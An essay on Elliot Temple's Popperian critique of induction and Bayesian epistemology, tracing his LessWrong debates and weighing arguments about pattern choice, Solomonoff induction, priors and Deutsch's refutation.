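# Elliot Temple's Popperian critique of induction and Bayesian epistemology

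## Temple, Popper and the Bayesian view in dispute

Elliot Temple is a philosopher who writes about rationality, knowledge and critical discussion, and posts on the forum LessWrong as "curi". Temple's system, Critical Fallibilism, builds mainly on the work of Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science. It also draws on the physicist David Deutsch, with whom Temple has discussed these questions at length. Since 2011 Temple has argued, first to LessWrong readers and later to effective altruists (a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good), that induction cannot work and that Bayes' theorem cannot explain how anyone creates knowledge. Most people who replied rejected both claims, and much of the dispute has been about how the debate should be conducted.

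### What Temple takes from Popper and Deutsch

Induction means inferring general claims or predictions from observed cases, or treating observed cases as support for them. Someone who has seen many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black, or that the next one will be, is reasoning inductively. In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies this, since observations of some ravens do not logically imply anything about the others. One could add the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, but the only apparent ground for that premise is that it has held so far, and relying on that is also induction.

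Popper accepted Hume's argument and recast it as a regress. A principle of induction would itself be a general claim about the world, so justifying it by experience would require a higher principle, which would require another above it, without end. Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach also accepted Hume's critique but looked for ways to keep induction. Popper concluded that science must be rational without it. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) is the best-known statement of how that could be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry ranks it among the pioneering classics of the field.

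Popper's replacement is Critical Rationalism, the theory that knowledge grows by guessing and by criticising the guesses. It rests on a logical asymmetry. One white raven contradicts "all ravens are black", but a million black ravens don't prove it. Popper therefore held that observations can count against a theory but never support it, so a theory that survives has merely not failed yet. Popperians call the opposing view, that ideas need or can gain positive support, justificationism. Critical Rationalism is also fallibilist, which means that any idea may be mistaken. This includes the report of the white raven, so people can reopen a refutation.

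Temple takes his emphasis on explanation from Deutsch. Deutsch's example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is the Greek myth in which the goddess Demeter makes the world cold while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth implies that the seasons are the same everywhere at once, which is false. But a believer can easily add that Demeter sends the cold somewhere far away when Persephone returns, and the patched myth is no worse than the original. The modern account, that the Earth's axis is tilted as it orbits the Sun, can't be patched in this way. If both hemispheres had summer together, the tilt could no longer be the explanation. A critic can therefore attack the myth as a bad explanation before testing any of its predictions.

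Deutsch also treats the growth of knowledge as evolution, and Temple insists that this is literally true. In the comments under Temple (2017), *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?*, the argument is that evolution applies to anything that replicates with variation and selection, including genes and ideas. For ideas, guesses supply the variation and criticism supplies the selection. On this view, knowledge is information adapted to a purpose, and it can serve that purpose without anyone having shown it to be true or probable. Temple (2026), in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, adds that a criticism must settle whether an idea fails at a stated purpose.

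### Bayes' theorem as a model of belief

Most of Temple's opponents hold some form of Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief comes in degrees that obey probability theory and change with evidence by Bayes' theorem. Such a degree of belief is a credence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the theorem is:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that before examining a plant, a gardener gives a probability of 0.2 (the prior) to the hypothesis that it has root rot. The gardener then notices yellow leaves, which appear on 90% of plants with root rot and 30% of plants without it. The probability of yellow leaves with root rot is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of yellow leaves without it is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The total probability of yellow leaves is therefore 0.42, and the gardener's new credence in root rot is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. This is more than double the prior, but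 root rot is still less likely than not. Another independent sign with the same likelihoods would raise the credence to about 0.69.

This had an obvious appeal for LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in March 2009 as a community blog for "refining the art of human rationality", according to the EA Forum's entry on it. The theorem turns the vague advice to follow the evidence into a rule. Two people with the same prior and the same likelihoods must end with the same credence, so if they disagree they can look for the prior or likelihood on which they differ. The LessWrong post *Rationalist Discourse Is Like Physicist Motors* counts among the basics of rationality that evidence is a systematic correlation between what one observes and how things are, and that one needs it to find the right hypothesis among all the possible ones. A Bayesian can also define support exactly, by saying that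 evidence supports a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability.

Temple does not dispute the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem, and has described the theorem as a way of not getting probability wrong. The gardener's problem is easy because the hypotheses and frequencies are already given. Temple objects when the hypothesis is a theory. A Bayesian would say that, under ordinary background assumptions, each black raven slightly supports "all ravens are black". Temple thinks the raven is only compatible with that theory, as it is with infinitely many rivals, and that compatibility gives no reason to believe any of them.

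### The course of the dispute

In early April 2011 Temple published five long posts on LessWrong in five days, and their scores fell from −1 to −38, as the user gjm recalled in a comment on *Less Wrong Lacks Representatives and Paths Forward* (curi, 2017). The lowest score went to "The Conjunction Fallacy Does Not Exist", about experiments in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Temple returned in October 2017, and LessWrong lists six posts by curi from 31 October to 22 November, the last an open letter to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?* also dates from that November, and its comments continued into December. On 5, 6 and 9 August 2020 Temple published three more posts on the conjunction fallacy, proposing that conformity and other social dynamics could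 explain at least part of the experimental results. Temple later wrote a post on decision making for the Effective Altruism Forum, before leaving that forum in December 2022 over a new licensing rule. The latest round began with *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, which Temple also posted on LessWrong. Ghost's directory page for Temple's own site, *Critical Fallibilism*, dates the article to 14 April 2026.

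The 2011 post on the conjunction fallacy shows how badly the two sides could misunderstand each other. According to gjm, Temple set out to refute the claim that people rate "X and Y" as more probable than Y for every X and Y, which no one believes. Yudkowsky removed the post, and curi later cited the removal as proof that Yudkowsky preferred administrative action to discussion. Although gjm thought the removal was a bad decision, gjm found it more likely that Yudkowsky acted because several readers had already concluded that further discussion was a waste of time.

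### The quarrel over how to debate

By 2017 Temple had come to think that disagreement about method was preventing progress on everything else. Writing as curi, he asked who would answer a published criticism of the Sequences, the Yudkowsky essays that form LessWrong's core reading, or correct the mistakes in them. He said the LessWrong users he had talked to each held their own mixture of views, mostly unwritten, and none would say that the LessWrong position was true. His own circle, he said, included people who claimed their philosophy was right as far as anyone knew and who undertook to answer every challenge to it.

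Temple calls the method behind this undertaking Paths Forward. Under it, a person should work out what they believe and state it publicly, either in their own words or by endorsing an existing text, in which case they are wrong if the text is wrong. Every criticism must then get an answer because, Temple argues, an ignored criticism might be correct, and someone who misjudges it and stays silent will stay wrong. To save effort, people can answer with a link to something already written or let like-minded colleagues reply for them.

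In *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?* Temple turned this into terms for critics of Popper:

- The critic must point to a criticism that is publicly available in English, whether their own or someone else's, by an author who understands Critical Rationalism and has checked Popper's replies to critics.
- It must have the form "idea X is false because Y". That the critic found Popper unconvincing is not enough.
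- The critic may bring a few specific chapters or papers at the start, but may not produce a new author each time an old one fails.
- If the criticism turns out to be mistaken, the critic must study Critical Rationalism.

Temple promised in return to answer or find someone who would, and to reconsider if no answer was available. I find the ban on endless substitution reasonable, because a person who is sure that some criticism of Popper must be right but won't say which has given Temple nothing to examine. The last condition is much weaker, because Temple named nobody to decide whether the criticism had failed. When the two parties disagree about that, as they normally do in philosophy, the critic must either accept Temple's verdict or appear to break the agreement.

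gjm gave the bluntest reply, "There is no Pope of LW". No one speaks for science, atheism or environmentalism either, and gjm thought that movements with a fixed doctrine and an official spokesperson have a poor record of telling truth from error. RealJustinCEO, a supporter of Temple's, answered that Temple only wanted someone who thought a set of ideas was true and would take questions about it. Temple then said that a spokesperson for something smaller, such as Bayesian epistemology, would be enough, as would someone who took responsibility only for their own views. This request is more modest than the one in the post, and LW's lack of a pope is not enough reason to reject it.

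The objection that Paths Forward takes too much time is stronger. Links and colleagues help only when somebody has already written a good answer, and gjm, having read Temple's account of the policy, expected it mainly to reward whoever had the most time to argue. Another user, ChristianKl, pointed out that there are many systems of thought and that studying one leaves less time for others. gjm also did not accept that LessWrong had ignored Popper, since readers had looked at Temple's case in 2011, commented on it and voted it down. Temple replied, correctly, that downvotes are not arguments, but readers had also responded to the posts with arguments.

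This dispute rests on a disagreement about probability. A Bayesian can decline to read a critic because the chance of learning something seems too small to justify the hours. Temple denies that anyone can know that chance, since some mistakes are of a kind nobody has thought of. The user Viliam countered that a judgement made at two in the morning, without sleep, is more likely to contain a mistake than one made at ten after a good night's sleep, even if no one can put an exact figure on the difference. Temple allowed that some kinds of error are partly predictable, but held that a known risk and an unknown one do not add up to an overall probability. He may be right about that, but people still have to choose what to read, and a comparison like Viliam's is enough for that choice.

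Temple's complaint about the critics' scholarship has better support. Viliam wrote an imaginary dialogue in which Popper defends a simple version of falsification, and IlyaShpitser, who was no ally of Temple's, told Viliam to read Popper before putting words in his mouth. Viliam conceded the point and asked Temple for a self-contained article explaining Temple's view of induction, the LessWrong view, and a case where the LessWrong view leads to an obvious error. Temple refused, saying that no one would state the LessWrong view. But Viliam had asked only for Temple's understanding of it, and one worked case would have given readers something to correct.

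Under *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?* one commenter listed the threads of 2011 and 2017 and said that their own debate with Temple had followed a "completely predictable trajectory" and had benefited neither side in six years. Another came about as close as anyone did to debating on Temple's terms, offering specific objections that started from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Popper. One was that an experiment refutes a theory only if one accepts the other theories behind the experiment, so the refutation fails unless those are proved. Temple answered that this demands a certainty Popper never claimed for refutations, and the commenter said they would read Popper's replies to critics.

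A different commenter could not imagine what argument Temple would accept, and asked for a link to a discussion in which someone had changed Temple's mind. Temple had spoken of being persuaded by Deutsch, but told the commenter to ask for such stories on Temple's own forum. This was a poor answer from someone who asks others to argue in public and to change their minds when they lose, though it does not show that Temple is never persuaded.

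In September 2020 LessWrong's moderators banned curi for two years. They announced the ban in *Open and Welcome Thread September 2020* (2020), calling the account by far the most downvoted in the site's history. Max Kaye objected that the account's karma had been rising and that readers had upvoted the recent posts on the conjunction fallacy. The old disagreement resurfaced in the thread, where one side said the ban denied Temple a chance to correct errors and the other said moderators must also consider the burden a user's presence places on everyone else.

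Temple's present terms for debate are milder. In *Debate Policy*, Temple describes a standing offer to debate as a safeguard against misjudging which critics deserve attention, and on LessWrong Temple now offers to put major effort into resolving a disagreement with anyone who explicitly asks. Temple still wants opponents to give a specific position to criticize. When a commenter in 2026 defended induction as prediction that does better than chance, Temple asked what method produced the predictions, and wanted one version of induction, preferably one set out in a book, that specified which of the many patterns in the data a person should infer.

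## Which pattern to infer from the data

Temple asks for a version of induction that specifies which pattern to infer, and this request summarizes his main argument against induction. He thinks nobody can meet it, because too many patterns fit any set of observations and no one has written down a usable rule for choosing among them.

### The argument from infinitely many patterns

Suppose an instrument gives the readings 2, 4 and 6. Most people would expect 8 next, because the formula 2n gives all three readings and predicts 8 for the fourth. But consider this formula, in which c can be any number:

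2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

The added term is zero at the first three readings, so the formula fits them whatever c is. At the fourth it gives 8 + 6c, which is 14 if c is 1 and 2 if c is −1. By choosing c, one can make the formula predict any number. A fourth reading would rule out all but one value of c. Adding the factor (n − 4) would then produce infinitely many new formulas that fit all four readings.

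Temple's argument, as he gave it in the thread under *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, applies this to all data:

1. Infinitely many patterns fit any finite set of past observations.
2. Many of them contradict one another. Some will fail soon, some much later and some never, and each of these groups is infinite.
3. The principle that patterns tend to continue therefore gives no guidance, since these patterns cannot all continue.
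4. Anyone who infers one pattern and not another must be using some further rule, and inductivists have not supplied one that works.

"The future resembles the past" fails at the third step. Whatever the next reading is, it will continue infinitely many patterns in the earlier readings and break infinitely many others. Temple illustrates this with an xkcd cartoon about American presidential elections, in which rules about who can't win hold until an election breaks them.

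Philosophers have long known a version of this problem. *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2022) lists "Goodman's problem of grue" among the standard forms of scepticism about induction. Nelson Goodman defined an object as grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the same observations fit the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Temple doesn't claim to have discovered such difficulties. He thinks many experts know about them and put up with them because they have given up on finding anything better.

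Hume asked what justifies an inference that people evidently make, whereas Temple denies that anyone has said what the inference is. For Temple, the main issue is the lack of a defined method that produces any results; it "isn't the quality of the results". He wants steps a person can follow, a worked example, and an account of which patterns to infer and why.

Temple's objection is that inductivists have no method for choosing which pattern to infer, even one that sometimes fails, so replying that induction never promised certainty doesn't answer it. Inductivists can be fallibilists, and *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) sets out that combination. Temple accepts that people can hold both views. He recalls disagreeing around 2013 with Deutsch, who maintained that everyone who believes in supporting arguments is really an infallibilist. Temple offered LessWrong's users as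 counterexamples.

### The appeal to simplicity

The natural reply is Occam's razor, which is to pick the simplest pattern that fits. For the readings 2, 4 and 6, it favours 2n over the longer formula. Solomonoff induction, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's idealised method of prediction, makes the idea exact. It gives every program that could run on some fixed general-purpose computer a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data and combines the others' predictions of the next observation according to their weights. A closely related measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string.

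A smaller example shows how weighting works with infinitely many rival patterns. Suppose a string of letters either consists of a's forever or switches permanently to b's at some point. The unbroken string has a probability of 1/2, a switch after the first letter 1/4, a switch after the second 1/8, a switch after the third 1/16, and so on, which adds up to 1. If the first three letters are a's, infinitely many patterns still fit, with a total probability of 5/8, but b comes next only if the switch is after the third letter. The probability of b is therefore 1/16 divided by 5/8, or 10%, and the probability of another a is 90%.

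So the number of patterns isn't an obstacle in itself. Temple's argument also needs the claim that nobody has a good reason to choose these weights over others, and here the argument has some force. If we swap the weights of the unbroken string and the switch after the third letter, the next letter after the same three a's is 80% likely to be b.

In 2017, in the comments under *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?*, Temple criticised Solomonoff induction because he expected someone to bring it up. He wrote that preferring shorter code gives an arbitrary answer, since "shorter doesn't mean truer". Often, he argued, an idea is shorter only because someone has cut the explanation, the background knowledge or the replies to critics. He added that this preference itself needs a defence. If people learn everything by induction, they must learn the preference that way too, but the inductivists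 he had met always defended their view with ordinary explanatory arguments in English.

One commenter objected that Solomonoff induction prefers the shorter hypothesis only when all else is equal, so a short hypothesis that the data contradict gains nothing. Temple replied that this was obvious and noted, correctly, that infinitely many ideas remain after the contradicted ones are ruled out.

The point about lost explanations is only partly right. Solomonoff induction ranks programs that reproduce the data by their length, and a good explanation can make a program shorter. A program that calculates the seasons from the tilt of the Earth's axis could cover every latitude, while one without the tilt might need a separate table for each city. But the program that uses the tilt need not explain why the tilt matters, and adding an explanation would lengthen it without improving its forecasts.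 Temple is right that ranking programs by length does not measure how well anyone understands the seasons.

His demand for a defence of the razor is harder to meet. There is a weak mathematical defence. Probabilities must add up to 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can each have a probability above one in a million, and every program beyond some length must fall below that level. This gives some bias towards simplicity, but any particular long program can still outrank any particular short one, so it would not stop someone from betting on the switch after the third letter.

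In 2026 Temple added that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and depends on the machine, and concluded that it is "not a usable approach". Both premises are true. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints a string requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Program lengths also vary with the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol command for "three a's and then b's", that pattern would be the simplest.

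Changing the language matters less as data accumulate, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. Solomonoff also proved that, if a computable process generates the data, the predictions converge on the right probabilities. But a translator may be far longer than a string of three letters, so the theorem doesn't help with a short record. People commonly use practical substitutes, such as file compressors and statistical penalties for extra parameters, but each has a built-in measure of simplicity that someone had to choose.

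### What counting parameters can show

One commenter in the 2017 thread tried to derive the preference for simplicity from probability theory instead of assuming it. The commenter imagined a class of simple models with three binary parameters, which have 8 possible settings, and a class of complex models with ten, which have 1,024. If each class starts with a probability of 1/2, split equally among its settings, each simple setting starts at 1/16 and each complex one at 1/2,048.

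Suppose that one simple setting and eight complex settings fit the data perfectly and that the data rule out all the others. The simple class keeps 1/16, and the complex class keeps 8/2,048, or 1/256. The odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the simple class, even though nobody penalised complexity, because the complex class had a larger share of its probability on settings that the data ruled out.

This is a real effect, and Bayesian statisticians use it to compare models. But the commenter went further and said that the laws of probability make the simplest of several equally good hypotheses the likeliest, which does not follow. The factor of 16 multiplies whatever odds one started with:

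| Prior odds, simple to complex | Odds after the data |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (equal classes) | 16 to 1 |
| 1 to 16 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 to 128 (all 1,032 settings equal) | 1 to 8 |

Giving every setting equal probability looks at least as impartial as giving every class equal probability, and it leaves the complex class ahead by 8 to 1. Probability theory permits all three priors, so the conclusion in favor of simplicity depends on which prior is chosen.

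Temple did not say this. He replied that the commenter had left out the epistemology behind the argument and had not dealt with explanations or criticisms. His reply missed a better objection based on the commenter's own numbers. The commenter also said that simpler models often generalise better in machine learning. That is evidence for the razor, but Hume said that any justification for using past success to predict future success would be circular.

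The commenter who had started from the Stanford Encyclopedia's objections to Popper accepted the dependence on a prior and used it against Temple, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. These establish roughly that no method of prediction is better than any other when averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. The letters a and b form sixteen strings of length four, and two of these, "aaaa" and "aaab", begin with three a's. If all sixteen are equally probable, seeing three a's gives no reason to expect a fourth. The commenter said that learning from experience requires a prior, such as a bias towards simplicity or an expectation that nearby places and times are alike. Nobody knows why these priors work, but they have worked so far.

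According to this reply, Temple is right that observations alone do not select a pattern, but his conclusion is wrong because observations and a stated prior together yield a definite prediction, by steps that anyone can check. A Popperian could correctly call the prior a guess. The two sides would then disagree about whether the guess becomes more credible as its predictions succeed, which is a narrower question than whether induction has a method.

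### The letter game

The commenter who defended induction in 2026 claimed only that it can predict better than chance, not that it provides certainty, explanations or the exact laws of nature. In a well-known philosophical example, a turkey expects to be fed each morning until the day the farmer kills it. Even that turkey is right on 364 days out of 365.

When Temple raised the infinity of patterns, the commenter proposed a game of guessing the next letter. After "aaa" anyone would guess a. If b comes instead, several simple continuations suggest themselves:

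- aaabaaabaaab…
- aaabbbaaabbb…
- aaabbbbccccddd…

Two of the three candidates have b as the fifth letter, so the commenter gave b a probability of 2/3. More complex candidates exist, but they get low weights. Temple asked what rule determines which patterns are simplest, and whether applying it already takes intelligence. The commenter answered that everyone knows "aaaaa" is simpler and that this is "no great mystery". Temple said he too had an answer in that easy case, but believed he had reached it by conjecture and refutation.

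The game is a good reply to anyone who thinks infinitely many patterns must leave people paralysed, but it is a poor account of a method. The figure of 2/3 comes from listing three patterns and counting them equally. Adding a fourth, in which the runs of a's grow longer (aaabaaaabaaaaab…), lowers the probability to 1/2. The rule behind the commenter's last pattern, which has three a's, four b's and four c's, is also unclear.

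Temple kept asking for the algorithm, and the commenter eventually posted one in a few lines of code. The program goes through a text and records which letter follows each pair of letters. It then predicts the next letter by giving the one that has most often followed the latest pair. On a long English text this would easily beat random guessing, since some letters follow a given pair far more often than others.

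The program does worse at the commenter's own game. After "aaab", the latest pair is "ab", and nothing has followed "ab" before, so the program makes no prediction for the fifth letter. By the end of "aaabaaabaaab", "aa" has been followed by "a" three times and by "b" three times. The program breaks the tie in favour of the letter that came first, "a", so it never predicts "b". It is right three times out of four, the same as if it always predicted "a". With a memory of three letters instead of two, it would get this pattern right every time. Someone has to choose the length of the memory, and that choice is effectively a prior.

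Temple did not test the program. He answered that nobody does science or philosophy that way, and that if induction has many implementations, people need a further procedure for deciding which to use when. He also said that the commenter had not defined induction and so had not shown that the program was an example of it. The commenter called this a selective demand for rigour, denied having claimed to explain all of science, and said that "a mishmash of imperfect methods" is all anyone has. The exchange ended when the commenter lost interest in Critical Fallibilism.

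Temple had changed standards by then. Early in the thread, Temple objected that nobody had defined an inductive method that produces any results, and the program is a method with every step written out. Whether it could serve as a general theory of thinking is a fair question, but it predicts letters even if it could not. It also counts as induction in the ordinary sense, since it draws predictions from observed cases. Temple had written that approaches based on patterns continuing "cannot possibly work" without a viable way to choose between patterns. That is false as a claim about all prediction from past cases. The program does not refute the narrower claim that no existing inductive rule explains how people create knowledge in general, which the commenter never disputed.

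The commenter also overreached in saying that choosing by simplicity "can be shown to work", since the thread contains no test of it. ChatGPT would have been a better example. Temple had asked whether any form of rule induction could take part in a philosophical debate, and ChatGPT, which runs on models that learned largely by predicting the next piece of text, can at least produce arguments in one. The commenter later pasted in a list from ChatGPT of animals that learn by repetition, such as Pavlov's dogs, and Temple declined to debate ChatGPT, but neither of them discussed how ChatGPT itself had learned. If they had, Temple might have replied that such training is trial and error.

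### Norton on science without induction

In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton considers Popper's theory the most responsible reaction in the 1930s to Hume's problem of induction. He also considers it a failure because, in his view, science is thoroughly inductive.

Norton is closer to Temple than to the LessWrong commenters on whether induction has a general rule. He thinks no set of universal formulas, however elaborate, can capture the inductive practice of science, and he concludes that induction never depended on them. According to his material theory of induction, facts about a subject warrant the inferences people make within it. For example, a chemist who finds that one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of an element generally share their melting point. The chemist can infer little about other waxes from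 one lump of wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

This explains why people reject silly patterns without measuring their length. Someone who knows that the readings 2, 4 and 6 came from a tank filling at a steady rate has a reason to expect 8. Temple could ask how people came to know the facts about tanks and elements, and a defender of the material theory would have to answer that other inductions, resting on other facts, supported them. Norton believes that Hume's problem dissolves once philosophers stop looking for universal rules. Even if he is right, he has not supplied the general procedure Temple asked for, since he denies that there is one.

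Norton also points to how scientists argue when critics attack their field. In defending evolution, the US National Academy of Sciences cited fossils, shared anatomy and DNA as evidence for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grades its findings by probability, with "very likely" meaning at least 90%, and it mentions Popper once in a report of nearly 2,400 pages. This is good evidence that Popper misdescribes how scientists present their reasons. It is weaker evidence against Temple, because he holds that people can describe their thinking as induction while succeeding by conjecture and criticism.

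Norton revives two older objections that are harder for Temple to deflect, because they apply the problem of choosing a pattern to Critical Rationalism itself. One is Reichenbach's point that when a theory fails, scientists face a huge range of possible replacements, and in pursuing the ones that look promising they are already judging what is probable. Einstein's work shows how much such judgements can matter. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an early version of his theory of gravity accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from earlier predictions. Einstein is not known to have complained about the shortfall, and he kept the theory for two more years.

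Wesley Salmon, Reichenbach's student, asked why anyone should act on a prediction if the theory behind it has merely not failed yet. After three a's, observation has refuted neither "a forever" nor "b from the fourth letter on". Temple answers that a critic can reject the switch to b as arbitrary, because nobody has explained why the letters should change at that point. The same criticism rules out a whole family of odd patterns. It is often a better guide than counting bits, since it can draw on whatever people know about where the letters come from. But a person who bets on another a is relying on unexplained switches being rare. *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* recommends acting on ideas with no known error over ideas known to be wrong, which is sensible, but it gives no reason to expect that the surviving idea will succeed.

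## Whether Bayesian updating explains how knowledge is created

A Bayesian can meet Temple's demand for a rule by stating a prior, and Bayes' theorem then determines how each observation changes it. Temple thinks this leaves out most of what a theory of knowledge should explain. In the comments under *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion* (curi, 2017), the user entirelyuseless linked to a Bayesian account of induction. Temple replied that an epistemology has to explain what makes an argument correct, how to evaluate ideas and how people learn, and that the account explained none of these. entirelyuseless made a large concession by answering that they had never called it an exhaustive epistemology, and most of the dispute is about how much that concession matters.

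### Where hypotheses come from

In Temple's theory, people learn by making guesses and rejecting the bad ones. Bayesian updating can at most do the rejecting. The gardener with the yellow-leaved plant compared two hypotheses, root rot and no root rot. If the plant lacks iron and nobody has thought of that, seeing more yellow leaves will not add iron deficiency to the hypotheses. Updating can make "no root rot" more probable without anyone learning what is wrong with the plant.

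In 2011, one commenter replied that dismissing Bayes' theorem because it doesn't create hypotheses is like calling a car's wheels useless because they can't do the engine's job. The engine in this analogy is Solomonoff induction, which starts with a weight for every computable hypothesis and so never has to invent one. But people don't search through all possible programs, so Solomonoff induction doesn't explain how they get their ideas.

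Another commenter, under *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* (2011), saw the same disagreement among Bayesians. When no setting of a statistical model fits the data, somebody has to find a different model. "Small-world" Bayesians think this takes some process other than Bayesian inference, while "large-world" Bayesians think a universal prior covers it. The commenter had never seen a large-worlder explain how anyone could carry out the search, and said small-worlders only gave their other process "magic names" such as judgement or criticism. The complaint about small-worlders also applies to Popper, who held that there is no method for having new ideas.

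Temple's view has support from Gelman and Shalizi, who use Bayesian methods professionally. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, they argue that the most successful Bayesian statistics fits hypothetico-deductivism, where researchers guess a model, derive its consequences and test them, better than it fits induction. Updating adjusts the parameters within a model, but checking and replacing the model are separate tasks.

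The objection that Bayes' theorem can't invent anything counts against anyone who offers the theorem as a replacement for Popper's theory of how knowledge grows, as Yudkowsky did when he wrote that a Bayesian revolution was "dethroning" Popper. It doesn't count against using the theorem only as a standard for belief.

### Judging explanations and values

Temple also wrote, in the comments under his post *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper* (2011), that Bayesian epistemology cannot create moral knowledge. Readers had been asking for a worked example, and that year a Popperian commenter offered the question of whether liberalism or socialism is correct. The Popperian approach was to ask what problem each is meant to solve and then look for criticisms. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that central planners can't calculate rationally without market prices. The commenter thought that nobody had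 answered this criticism of socialism, while the best modern liberalism had no outstanding criticism. The commenter then asked what prior a Bayesian would give liberalism and what evidence would change it.

The Bayesian in the exchange admitted to almost never assigning numbers. They used an imaginary ideal reasoner to judge which kinds of thinking are legitimate. They would not judge liberalism as a whole, because it is a bundle of claims and is unlikely to be right in every part. Ten independent claims that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true. The Bayesian preferred to assess the claims separately, state one's values precisely and choose the policies that serve them best. The Popperian answered that the parts of liberalism depend on one another, so removing one creates a problem for the rest.

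Considering the parts of liberalism separately is good advice, since a country can adopt free trade without the rest. But as Temple argued, Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which values to state. The Popperian did little better, because many economists have replied to Mises and the Popperian method can only settle whether their replies succeed through more argument.

When the values are given, the Bayesian has an advantage because a programmer can write the procedure down. Suppose the gardener's plant is worth £20, root rot will kill it, and a £5 treatment always works. With a credence of 0.43 in root rot, leaving the plant alone has an expected cost of about £8.60, so the gardener should treat it even though root rot is less likely than not. One LessWrong commenter said that talk of good explanations would be more useful if Popperians could say how an AI might recognise one. A Popperian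 gave Deutsch's answer, that a good explanation is hard to change while still solving the same problem, but nobody in the thread turned that into a procedure.

### Arguing for Bayes without Bayes

When Temple said nobody had proved that Bayesian epistemology was right, a commenter referred him to the first two chapters of *Probability Theory* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Temple read them and found that Jaynes had assumed the main point. Jaynes describes a policeman who sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery and concludes that the man is a thief. His conclusion doesn't follow logically, but Jaynes asks readers to grant that it has some degree of validity. Temple refused, and said that the mathematics that follows may be rigorous but can't persuade anyone who rejects the assumption.

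A reader then asked which premise of Cox's theorem Temple rejected. The theorem assumes that real numbers can represent degrees of plausibility, that these degrees qualitatively match common sense, and that different valid ways of reaching a result agree. Together, these assumptions imply that the degrees must obey the rules of probability. Temple's objection comes before any of these assumptions, because he denies that evidence gives a theory any degree of plausibility.

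He also asked how "X supports Y" differs from "X is consistent with Y". The Bayesian answer is that X supports Y if it raises the probability of Y. The gardener's yellow leaves are consistent with both root rot and its absence, but they raise the probability only of root rot.

The harder issue is whether theories have probabilities in the way that a plant's diseases do. In 2017 Viliam described two barrels, one with 90 white balls and 10 black and the other with the numbers reversed. Someone picks a barrel at random and draws four white balls and one black, putting each ball back before drawing the next. The odds are then 729 to 1 that they have the mostly white barrel. Fallibilist, a supporter of Temple's, answered that events have probabilities and theories don't. This was too brief, because "this is the mostly white barrel" is a hypothesis, and it has a probability. But its prior of 1/2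 comes from the random choice of barrel, and no such random choice gives general relativity a prior.

Another defence of Bayes in 2011 was the Dutch book argument that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. They pay £1.20 and are sure to get back only £1. A Popperian asked for the rules that made this a good argument. The commenter replied that nobody can set up rules for argument without arguing for them.

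That reply is correct, and it means that ordinary argument comes first and Bayes' theorem can't be the whole of epistemology. *Bayesian Epistemology*, a survey by the philosophers Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger that a commenter had recommended, says that its subject complements traditional epistemology and does not aim to replace it. Temple went further and answered that, since Popper had refuted traditional epistemology, Bayesian epistemology was refuted too. But a Bayesian only has to borrow from traditional epistemology the idea that people can sometimes recognise a good argument, and Temple needs that idea as well.

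### Deutsch's refutation

In 2017 Temple linked to Deutsch's *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*, a short argument that doesn't depend on where priors come from. Deutsch argues against the view that science aims to increase our credence in true theories and that rational credences obey probability theory.

Deutsch argues that the quantity science tries to maximise is not a probability. Suppose the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun has an amount q of this quantity. If the quantity were a probability, the theory's negation would have 1 − q. But Deutsch gives the negation none, because "nuclear fusion does not power the Sun" doesn't explain anything. He adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so their conjunction has probability zero, yet it contains some understanding of the world. He also argues that physicists who expect better theories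 to replace today's must believe that today's are false, even though their deepest knowledge consists of those theories and not of their negations.

A commenter objected that the negation of T is a collection of rival explanations, such as oxidation and gravitational collapse, and that negative findings can be valuable. Michelson and Morley's discovery that light doesn't travel through an ether helped lead to special relativity. A defender of Deutsch replied that the negation also covers possibilities that explain nothing. The defender was right, but the ether example still shows that a negation can have some value to science.

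The commenter suggested replacing each of the two conflicting theories with the claim that it gives approximately correct results in certain circumstances. Both claims can be true and highly probable. The defender called this instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. The criticism fits the commenter's wording, which mentions results but not why they occur.

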